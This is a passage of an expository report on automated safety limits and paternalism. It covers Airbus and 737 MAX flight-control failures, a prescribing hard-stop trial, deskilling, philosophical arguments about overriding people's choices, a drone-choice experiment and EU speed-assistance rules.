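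To stay level, the commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back. The emergency handbook had no suitable procedure, so the crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested switching off the third data unit, the one with the working sensor. That changed nothing, and the crew switched it on again. Later the technicians looked at the recorded angles and suggested switching off the second unit. Doing so put the aircraft into alternate law, which ended the protection and let the crew use the autopilot again. Finding this solution had taken 55 minutes. Airbus's bulletin made switching off two of the three units an official procedure, and EASA made it compulsory the next day.

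The same two sensors had frozen on an A320 near Perpignan in November 2008. Water had got into them during a rinse of the aircraft three days earlier, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The crew were testing the low-speed protection, but the false angle was too low to trigger it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

A limit can also go wrong when every sensor is working. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* describes a landing in wind shear that the captain tried to abandon. The protection against stalling worked against the pilots' attempt to climb, and the aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down at 4.35 g and was damaged beyond repair. The investigators thought the software probably anticipated a high angle of attack only because both pilots pulled their sidesticks at the same time.

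### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has a conventional control column, but its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and could make the column lighter to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Certification rules forbid that, since a light column makes it easier to pull too far. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail. MCAS was partly a defence against pilots' errors and partly a way to save airlines money, because Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training for it.

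MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this left it vulnerable to a false reading from that sensor. On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to push the nose down even while the pilot pulled back. MCAS was still nominally a soft limit, because the pilot could override it. Thumb switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed it, but if the sensor reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, the pilot had to cut power to the trim motor with a switch behind the thrust levers.

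On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew switched off the trim motor. They completed the flight, but their fault report did not mention that they had switched off the motor or that the stall warning had been active throughout.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with 189 people on board. They had no way of knowing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. Over about five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the captain trimmed it back up each time. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts. About a minute later the stabilizer was almost at its nose-down limit, and the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft dived into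 the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim it out each time. The captain did so 21 times in a row, but the first officer, who took over during an emergency that neither man understood, did not. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds.

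Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous", so according to AirInsight it did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that can reveal single points of failure. In the simulator, Boeing had tested an unwanted stabilizer movement of only 0.6 degrees, the maximum at high speed, although MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speed. According to investigators' slides in *Nine factors that contributed to Lion Air 737 MAX crash* (2019), relying on one sensor met all certification requirements.

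After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise the fault and switch off the trim motor. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS. The crew switched off the motor, but this also disabled their own electric trim and left them with a hand-turned wheel, which they could not move against the force of the air at that speed. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

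Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, and that their American and French counterparts took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments. NTSB (2023) criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance. The criticism has some merit, since the crew had left the engines at take-off thrust, which made the aircraft faster and the wheel harder to turn. But pilots should not have to fly almost faultlessly when a limit meant to protect people from their errors fails.

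### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020.

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | 737 MAX crashes | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Three units, one sending false spikes | Three sensors, two frozen at the same angle | Two sensors, but MCAS used one | MCAS compares both and shuts off if they differ by 5.5° or more |
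| Machine's authority | No response to the stick for about 2 seconds | Continuous nose-down command, which a long pull could counter | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer each time, repeatedly | One activation per high-angle event, never more than the column can counter |
| Crew's knowledge | Knew of the protection but not the fault | Knew of the protection but had no procedure | Lion Air: none. Ethiopian: a bulletin after the first crash | Description in the manual, simulator training, a working alert when sensors disagree |
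| Way to disconnect | None the crew could identify | Switching off a data unit, after 55 minutes | Switches that also disable the pilots' electric trim | Same switches, revised checklists |

Boeing intended every MAX to have the alert in the last column from the start, to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed. But a software error tied the alert to an optional display that only about 20% of airlines had bought, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

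Extra sensors gave only limited protection. Both Airbuses had three sensors and software to compare them, but false data still got through, in one case because of its timing and in the other because two sensors failed in the same way. The redesigned MAX compares two sensors, which can show that one is wrong but not which one. Shutting MCAS off is sensible when they disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. The comparison would miss two sensors frozen at the same angle, but MCAS would then act only once, and the pilot could hold the nose up with the column. The cap on MCAS's authority is probably the most valuable change, because it also protects against faults that nobody has thought of.

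The outcomes make the difference between the Airbus and Boeing designs look larger than it is. The Qantas and Lufthansa crews had more than 30,000 feet to recover in, while the Lion Air crew had about 5,000. But the two Airbus crews' aircraft also began to respond to their inputs within seconds or when they pulled the stick fully back, and the crews could diagnose the problem without rushing.

The crashes also complicate the accident statistics that favour envelope protection. Airbus classes the MAX as a third-generation jet, so if it counts these two crashes as loss of control, an automated limit caused part of that generation's worse record.

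### A hard stop on two drugs

Hospitals can run randomized trials of limits in prescribing software, whereas nobody can randomly assign airline pilots to fly with or without a protection for six months. In August 2006, Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues began such a trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. It involved warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect.

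Soft warnings have a poor record in prescribing. Clinicians ignore many of them, especially those that seem unimportant, according to PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a US government summary of the trial. A review of earlier research by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

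Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first group, the computer blocked orders for the two drugs together, and the clinician had to phone the pharmacy to get the order through. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop", but for the clinician it was a hard limit, since only someone else could lift it. The second group worked under standard practice, though accounts differ on what that was. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes an on-screen warning that clinicians could easily override, while a blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), describes a call from a pharmacist.

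The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the other group's rate, 194 alerts would have stopped about 26 orders, so the hard stop accounts for roughly 85 more.

Four patients in the hard-stop group received a drug late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because of these delays. It is unclear whether the delays harmed anyone. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, stated that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as telling a journalist that the stop "actually hurt people".

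Comparing 85 abandoned orders with four delays does not show that the board was too cautious, because an abandoned order is not the same as a prevented bleed. Most patients who take both drugs do not bleed seriously, and the main result does not separate bad orders from those the clinician had good reason to place. A doctor who had forgotten about the warfarin would endorse the stop, but a doctor who was treating a dangerous infection for which this antibiotic was the best drug, and who planned to watch the patient's clotting closely, would not.

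The researchers found the delays because they were watching for them. A hospital that installs a hard stop without monitoring its effects may never learn about the resulting delays. *Unintended effects of a computerized alert to prevent drug interactions* (Global Family Doctor, 2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that such programmes need formal evaluation and monitoring for unintended consequences.

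After the trial, the Penn hospitals had a pharmacist call any clinician who ordered both drugs. A pharmacist can ask what the clinician intends, which Billings thought a monitor needed to know. But if the blog is right about the second group, the hospitals went back to the arrangement that had stopped only 13.5% of the orders.

Later research is more favorable to hard stops. *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies. Hard stops worked better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them directly. But only 11 of the 32 reported on unintended consequences, which included delayed care and staff avoiding the blocked procedure. The published studies may therefore make hard stops look safer than they are.

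### Losing practice at what the machine prevents

A limit that works perfectly can still do harm over the years if people lose the skill it replaces. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When automation takes over routine work, operators lose the practice that work gave them, but they still have to step in when something goes wrong and they need more skill than usual.

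Airline pilots who fly with automation do lose some skill, though their manual control holds up better than one might guess. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 pilots on an approach flown by hand (*Flying the Needles*, 2016). Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely, and recent practice mattered more than earlier experience.

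But these studies mainly measure the effect of autopilots and navigation computers, so they give little reason to blame envelope protection for the results. Airline pilots don't stall their aircraft on ordinary flights, with or without a limit, so the limit deprives them of little practice. The limit is more likely to give them a bad habit, because pulling the stick fully back, as Airbus teaches for escaping terrain, can stall the aircraft in alternate law.

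Medicine has newer evidence, also from a tool that assists people without blocking them. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, but a drop of six percentage points within months is large for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

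People usually reply that training can restore the skill. Since 2019 the FAA has required US airlines to have pilots practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator, where a mistake harms no one and an instructor can switch the protections off. This is a good answer for the physical skill, which a pilot can refresh in a few sessions.

Recognising the emergency is harder to train. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots handled these events well when they came as they usually do in training, but responded more slowly and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. It would help if airlines varied the scenarios and stopped announcing them, but instructors can only include failures they know about. Before the Lion Air crash,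 no airline could have trained its pilots to deal with MCAS, because Boeing had not told the pilots it existed.

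## Paternalism and the value of an option

A pilot who pulls into a stall does not want to stall, so software that stops him seems to take nothing from him. John Stuart Mill made the same argument in *On Liberty* (1859) about a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill held that an official, or anybody else, could seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one desires and the man did not desire to fall into the river.

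Mill allowed others to forcibly stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge only where the harm was certain. If the bridge is merely risky, he thought, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Those exceptions cover several people in the cases so far. The student pilot who passed out in his F-16 could not think at all, and the China Airlines captain was so absorbed in a failing engine that he let his aircraft slow down. But the exception for excitement is easy to apply too broadly. Everybody is agitated in an emergency, and a designer could use that to justify overruling any pilot when he most needs his own judgement.

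### Soft and hard paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will do the person good.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person isn't acting voluntarily, for example because he is drugged or doesn't know a vital fact. Hard paternalism permits interference with voluntary choices too. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by the philosopher Richard Arneson, traces his rejection of hard paternalism to a doctrine of personal sovereignty that gives a competent adult the final say over his own life.

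The encyclopedia adapts Mill's bridge example to show the difference between soft and hard paternalism. Suppose a man about to cross an unsafe bridge speaks only Japanese and cannot understand a shouted warning. A soft paternalist would hold him long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would let him go. A hard paternalist might keep holding him.

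Hard and soft paternalism do not correspond to hard and soft limits. The man on the bridge cannot break free, so the grip on him is a hard limit, yet soft paternalism permits it. A soft limit can also be hard paternalism. Mill thought taxing drink purely to discourage drinkers differed from a ban only in degree. The same objection applies to a steering wheel that stiffens, purely for the driver's own good, when he knows exactly what he is doing.

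### Whether stopping an error is paternalism

Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was really paternalism at all. Applied to error mitigation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The person has an aim, and the action he is about to take would defeat it.
2. He is going ahead only because he doesn't realise this, and he would stop if he did.
3. Nobody can make him realise it in time.
4. Under those conditions, stopping him does not interfere with his choice.
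5. Paternalism requires interference with a person's choice.

So stopping him is not paternalism. The argument is sound for the man on the bridge, but automated limits often fail to meet one of its conditions.

The designer has to guess in advance what every user of the machine will be trying to do. That is easy when an action leads to certain disaster, since hardly any pilot near the ground wants a stall. It is much harder when the action is only risky, because the designer has to guess how much risk the user would accept. Prescribing software, for example, can detect that a doctor has ordered two interacting drugs, but not why the doctor combined them.

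It also matters whether the person is wrong about the facts or merely has unusual values. In a pair of examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one man jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, and another jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Holding back the first man serves his own aim, but the second would have his aim replaced with somebody else's.

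In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe makes a related distinction between judging a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook and judging her mistaken by an outside one. He counts her "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own outlook. This is risky because a designer could decide that the ideal pilot never wants a steep turn and then claim to be serving the actual pilot's aims. The endorsement test avoids this problem by accepting the person's own appetite for risk as it is.

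The condition about ignorance limits how long a machine may hold someone back. Holding back the man at the bridge is no longer justified once he understands the danger. Auto GCAS roughly meets this condition, because it returns control when the flight path clears the terrain and lets the pilot cancel at any time. The A320's load limit does not, because if a pilot sees that 2.5 g will not clear the ground and pulls for more, the software still holds the aircraft to 2.5 g, even though he is not ignorant of anything relevant. Airbus can reply that this will almost never happen and that an override would cause more crashes than it prevented. That may well be true, but Airbus would still be conceding that the limit sometimes overrules a real choice.

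Mill thought the law could require a label on poison because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. He was presumably not thinking of a buyer who had already read the same label many times. Clinicians who override most of their drug alerts clearly do wish not to be told again, so a warning can fail even when there is plenty of time to consider it.

The failure of a badly designed warning doesn't prove that a hard limit is necessary. The Citigroup trader could click through every soft warning without reading it. Requiring the trader to type the intended total, which the software would then compare with the total it had calculated, might have exposed the error. Designers should try a check like this before imposing a hard limit.

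A safety limit can also avoid the charge of paternalism if the person it restricts has consented to it. An aircraft owner who pays Garmin for a system that pushes back in steep turns has agreed to it beforehand. Most airline pilots have agreed to envelope protection only by taking the job.

Taken strictly, the argument covers fewer limits than engineers might hope. It covers stall protection near the ground and an automatic pull-up for an unconscious pilot. Many other useful limits are paternalistic to some degree, or need a justification unrelated to the person's own good.

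### Conly's defence of coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks the charge of paternalism is not so serious. In her 2013 book *Against Autonomy*, she argues that governments should often force people to use better means to reach the goals they already have. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review by Jennifer Denbow, explains Conly's reasoning. People want to lose weight but eat too much, and they want to stay solvent but borrow too much. Conly holds that this irrationality is "intractable", meaning that neither care nor introspection can cure it. If she is right, explaining the danger to people will often not change what they do.

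She would allow a coercive rule only if it promotes a long-term goal of the people it restricts, is likely to work, has benefits worth its costs, and is the most efficient way to get the result. By these standards she defends limits on restaurant portions, a ban on trans fats and rules that stop people taking out loans they probably can't repay. According to the extract in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads her as saying that Mill was quite wrong about people's ability to choose well, and that governments should decide each case on its costs and benefits.

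Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two arguments in Mill, though: a utilitarian one, that interference usually does more harm than good, and another, that free choice has an absolute value. The utilitarian argument can establish only a presumption against interfering. Conly's evidence of bad decisions weakens that presumption but does not affect the other argument. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, replies to her along similar lines, arguing that respect for other people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare.

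Denbow objects that Conly blames individuals for problems that companies create. Fast-food restaurants, for example, enlarged their portions to make more money. A customer can get around a portion limit by ordering twice, so the rule mostly restricts the restaurant. Denbow also warns that experts have tended to doubt the competence of the people with the least power.

That objection applies well to machines. The trader at Citigroup filled in the wrong box, but someone else had designed the screen. A manufacturer who assumes that users are irrational may restrict them when it would be better to fix the controls.

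It is also hard for a safety limit to leave people's ends alone. Two drivers may both want to arrive soon and to arrive alive, yet accept different amounts of risk to save ten minutes. A rule that imposes one driver's trade-off on the other leaves him with both goals but changes their relative weight, and how he weighs the goals is a large part of what makes them his.

Conly's case is stronger in a cockpit than in a restaurant, because pilots in an emergency want much the same thing and there is good evidence that some of them pull back on the controls when they should push forward. But she also requires the most efficient measure, so a hard limit fails her test if a soft limit works as well. The accident figures for Airbus and Boeing are not enough to establish which works better.

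### The last word over machines

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas named the worry about paternalistic machines in *Technology paternalism* (2006). The paper concerns ubiquitous computing, the idea that computers will disappear into everyday objects and act without anyone noticing them. They feared that coded rules would turn machines into "absolute" forces, as quoted in Nova's *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (2008). They identified engineers, marketers and regulators as the possible patrons behind these rules, and did not blame the machines for following them.

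As a remedy, they proposed that people should have a general right to overrule decisions made by technology, and that designers should consider any exception very carefully. In this report's terms, that would make soft limits the default.

Nova gives a good reason for that default. Suppose a smart fridge learns an elderly woman's habits and calls the emergency services because she hasn't opened it for two weeks, but she has simply decided on impulse to visit her grandson. No designer can list every such exception, but the person involved usually knows about it. Rogers objected to hard limits in airliners for much the same reason.

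The term covers too much. One of Spiekermann and Pallas's examples is a car that beeps when the driver hasn't fastened her seat belt. The beep is annoying, but she can ignore it and drive on, so she already has the last word. In *Technology Paternalism*, Tangens (2021) complains about a kettle that beeps when somebody switches it on, changes its temperature, lifts it or puts it back. The kettle is badly designed, but that is a much smaller problem than a machine that stops people from using it.

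Spiekermann and Pallas recognized that the right to the last word also has a drawback. Keeping control takes attention, and these systems are meant to need none. Someone who wants the last word over fifty devices has to monitor all of them. The right is also useless to a pilot who has fainted, and a hostile pilot would use it to kill people. Both cases are plausible candidates for the carefully considered exceptions.

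Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, asked whether the workplaces that adopt such machines were already paternalistic. They studied road construction and maintenance in Britain, where safety rules governed much of the work before sensors arrived. In such a setting, a machine may just be enforcing a restriction that workers already faced. Managers might see satellite tracking in a van as a safety measure, while drivers saw it as an instrument of control, a toy or a status symbol. Both workers and managers used the language of health and safety to get what they wanted.

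Having a machine enforce an old rule still removes a foreman's option to overlook a sensible breach. But the study raises an awkward question about who should have the last word. The definition that Kinder and colleagues quote from Spiekermann and Pallas concerns machines that their owners cannot overrule, but the road worker doesn't own the van and the airline captain doesn't own the A320.

### Authority held for somebody else

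An airline knows about the A320's automated safety limits when it buys the aircraft. Any claim the captain has to overrule them must come from his job, which gives him authority over the aircraft for the sake of the people in it. This professional discretion differs from personal liberty as a trustee's control of a fund differs from his control of his own savings.

Mill's defence of liberty applies to conduct that affects only the person himself. He held people accountable for conduct that endangers others, although he did not think such danger always justifies interference. A captain with 200 passengers therefore cannot object to envelope protection by saying that the risk is his to take. To answer him, Airbus needs evidence that passengers are safer with the limit than without it, rather than a theory of paternalism.

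The captain still has two good objections. He can argue that the limit makes the passengers less safe, as Rogers did about the load limit, or that it is unfair to hold him responsible for an outcome he could not control. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to handle the complaint about fairness. It calls the use of a system ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object, and it counts constraints on autonomy among the burdens that must fall fairly. A captain could reasonably object to losing command while keeping the blame. The better remedy might be to change the liability rules rather than the software.

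When the owner of a light aircraft flies alone over empty country, only his own life is at risk, so an automated safety limit needs a different defence than it would if he were carrying passengers. The same software can therefore be paternalistic when he flies alone and a protection for others when he doesn't.

In medicine, a limit on a professional can also restrict a patient's private choice. Suppose a patient understands that two drugs together may make her bleed but wants them anyway because she fears the infection more. A hard stop on the doctor's order then overrules the patient. The encyclopedia calls this impure paternalism. Its example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who know the risk. Airline passengers have not accepted the risk of a stall, so a limit on their pilot is closer to a law against factory pollution.

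### Counting options

If liberty is doing what one desires, as Mill says in his bridge example, then removing an option that nobody wants doesn't reduce anyone's liberty. Thomas Hobbes had accepted this, and thought that a locked door to a tennis court was no obstacle to a man until he wanted to play. In the twentieth century, Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by losing his wish to leave. If that is absurd, options that people don't want must also have some value.

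The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed a way to compare them in 1990. They started from three assumptions about a person's freedom:

- Any two situations with a single option offer equal freedom, namely none.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of the sets offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three orders sets by the number of options they contain. For a driver at a crossroads, having only "left" ranks equal to having only "right". Adding "straight on" to both keeps them equal, so left and straight on together rank equal to right and straight on. Having left and right ranks above having left alone, and adding "straight on" to both preserves that order, so three roads rank above two. If the car refuses to turn left because another vehicle is in the driver's blind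 spot, he drops from three options to two. Under this ranking, he would lose exactly as much if the car refused to go straight on for no reason.

That is the main objection to the rule. Amartya Sen, also an economist, complained that under it, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu also had doubts. Under their rule, a traveller who can take a train gains as much freedom from a second car in another colour as from a first car, although the second car barely adds to the ways she can travel.

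The rule also requires separate options, which a control stick does not provide. If the options between 2.5 g and 3.5 g come in steps of half a g, as with the button that Rogers wanted, the A320 removes two of them. If they come in steps of a tenth of a g, it removes ten, although the pilot has the same freedom in both cases.

Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting only the options that a reasonable person might want. This works much better. Nobody reasonable wants to stall an airliner at 200 feet, so removing that option takes away no freedom. But a reasonable pilot could want to pull 3.5 g to avoid a hillside, or to depressurize a cabin full of smoke, so blocking those actions reduces the pilot's freedom even if no pilot ever tries them. However, somebody has to decide who counts as reasonable, and with automated limits that person is usually the designer.

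Mill treated a voluntary choice as evidence that what a person chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, to them. A hard limit also destroys this evidence by preventing the choice. If pilots can overpower a soft limit, the manufacturer can look at when they did so and learn that the threshold is wrong. With a hard limit, the recordings show only how often pilots pushed against it.

### Closed doors and doorkeepers

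The philosopher Philip Pettit extended Berlin's argument. If a prisoner can't free himself by giving up his wishes, Pettit argued, he can't free himself by charming the guard either. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes, but only with the master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Pettit says a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, even if they never use it.

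Brey (2006), discussing technologies that steer behaviour, imagines a car whose navigation system puts parts of a town off-limits whenever the city government thinks this is a good idea. The example closely fits Pettit's worry. Most drivers might never want to enter those areas, so they have lost nothing by the standard of Mill's bridge, but where they can drive now depends on an official's opinion.

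The A320's bank limit is quite different from Brey's example. It is a published number, and no engineer can tighten it during a flight in response to how the pilot is flying. Pilots can plan around it much as they plan around a mountain. MCAS was worse in this respect because Boeing had left it out of the manual. A car comes closer still to Brey's example if its maker can change its limits overnight with a software update that the owner cannot refuse.

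Pettit's concern is therefore not a reason to prefer soft limits as such. A hard limit may involve no domination if the people subject to it know what it is, had some say in setting it and can challenge it. A soft limit that the manufacturer can harden at any time leaves the user dependent on the manufacturer's goodwill. For both kinds, it would be reasonable to ask who can change the limit and who has to be told.

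### The chance to act rightly

Some legal scholars object even to limits that work perfectly. Roger Brownsword contrasts ordinary rules, which people can break, with "technological management", which leaves them no way to do so. A golf club can ask its members not to misuse the carts, or it can buy carts that cannot leave the permitted paths. The restricted carts protect the grass better, but members no longer have to consider anyone else's interests. Brownsword thinks that a moral community needs people who do the right thing because it is right, and that this requires being able to do wrong.

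Michael Rich made a related argument about crime in 2013. One of his examples is a car that won't start if the driver has drunk too much. Such a car prevents the offence, but it also stops the driver from choosing to obey the law. In *Resistance is futile*, an interview in Leiden University's newspaper, Mare, the researcher Bibi van den Berg says she meets at least ten such devices on her way to work. She accepts that a car is safer if it won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt, but it bothers her that people no longer have to think about the rules, or even notice that there are any.

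The obvious reply is that preserving a drunk driver's chance to exercise his conscience does not justify other people's deaths. This is convincing when the harm to others is serious, and one lock still leaves people many other chances to act well. The argument for preserving those chances is stronger against a large number of small locks that are each sensible but together leave people little to decide.

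The argument that safety limits deprive people of the chance to act well hardly applies to error mitigation. A driver who hits the accelerator while meaning to brake is not making a moral decision, so a car that cuts the power does not deprive him of that chance. The argument does apply to limits that stop violations, such as speed limiters.

A weaker version of this argument does apply to mistakes of judgement. Pope, a legal scholar who defends some hard paternalism, lists the developmental value of choice among the arguments against paternalism. People learn to choose well by making choices, including some bad ones. This is a good reason to let a student pilot fly a clumsy approach with an instructor beside her, but not to let an airline captain learn about stalls with passengers on board.

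### Ten drone flights

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, analysed results from 274 people recruited online to measure how people feel when software removes their options. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which a simulated delivery drone faced bad weather, a technical fault or an obstacle towards the end. The screen then showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one.

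One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, the software greyed out all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the software always left it available. In the tenth, the researchers made every action fail so that everyone would experience at least one crash.

Participants with a single button made better decisions than each of the other groups. They could fail only by not pressing it, so the experiment's design largely guaranteed this result. The advantage would shrink with less reliable software, and it would disappear once the software was right less often than people choosing among all six actions. The single-button group also decided faster. By the ninth video, its members took about 2.9 seconds, while the other groups took 3.5 or 3.6.

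But participants in the single-button group felt less autonomous than everyone else, and they found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six options did. Motivation did not differ between the groups. The following figures, calculated from the statistical model in Faas and colleagues, show how much higher the other groups rated their autonomy than this group did, on a scale from 1 to 7.

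| Selectable actions | After video 1 | After video 5 | After video 9 | After video 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Four | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Six | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The researchers concluded that the effect grew over time. It clearly grew between the first and fifth videos, but after that the pattern is less consistent, and the gap shrank with two buttons. The last column is also hard to interpret because the single-button group had just pressed the only button available and been told that the drone had crashed, which would make most people feel powerless however long they had been doing the task.

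Participants with two options felt about as autonomous as those with six, contrary to what the counting rule suggests. People may care a lot about having some alternative but little about having several more. If that holds for pilots, envelope protection should hardly bother them on an ordinary day, since it removes a few extreme manoeuvres and leaves thousands of normal ones. However, feeling autonomous is poor evidence of being autonomous. Faas and colleagues point out that an employer could keep workers content with choices that make no practical difference.

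Among the participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions. Each extra point on the autonomy scale was associated with an increase of about five percentage points. Which caused which is unclear, because participants learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, and success may well have made them feel more autonomous.

The participants were probably novices, and no real drone was at risk. The researchers suspect that expert drone pilots would mind the restriction more than professional overseers, who may be used to stepping in only occasionally.

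## Limits on people who know the risk

Nobody in the drone experiment wanted to crash, so software that removed the wrong buttons helped participants do what they wanted. Many drivers who break a speed limit have read the sign and want to go faster anyway, so holding them back serves no aim of theirs. The case for doing it rests mainly on the danger to other people. Speeding killed over 11,000 people in the United States in 2024, according to Families for Safe Streets' *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), a statement by a campaign group of crash survivors and bereaved relatives. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety regulator, reports 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, the usual American limit.

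But some speeding drivers missed the sign, and some drunk drivers believe they are sober. A limit on speed or alcohol also stops these drivers, and for them it is error mitigation.

### How a car finds the speed limit

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a car's speed with the legal limit, which it finds by reading road signs with a camera, looking up the car's position on a digital map, or both. The European Union has required ISA in every new car since 2024, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

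The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets the manufacturer choose how the car responds. The car may flash a dashboard warning followed by a sound or a vibrating accelerator pedal, push the pedal back against the driver's foot, or cut engine power ("speed control" in the regulation).

The audible warning starts after six seconds if the car is just over the limit, and after three if it is at 130% of the limit. To avoid annoying the driver, the sound must stop within five seconds, and it returns only after something changes, such as a lower limit. If nothing changes, a driver can speed for an hour and hear only five seconds of beeping.

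Speed control starts within 1.5 seconds. The driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder, and the regulation forbids designs that require pressing it all the way down. Speed control then does not resume until the driver slows to the limit, takes their foot off the pedal for more than six seconds or reaches a lower limit. Even the strongest form of ISA is therefore a softer limit than Boeing's, because a 777's control wheel keeps pushing back for as long as the pilot banks too far.

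Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), intelligent speed assistance (ISA) must let drivers exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers can also switch it off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

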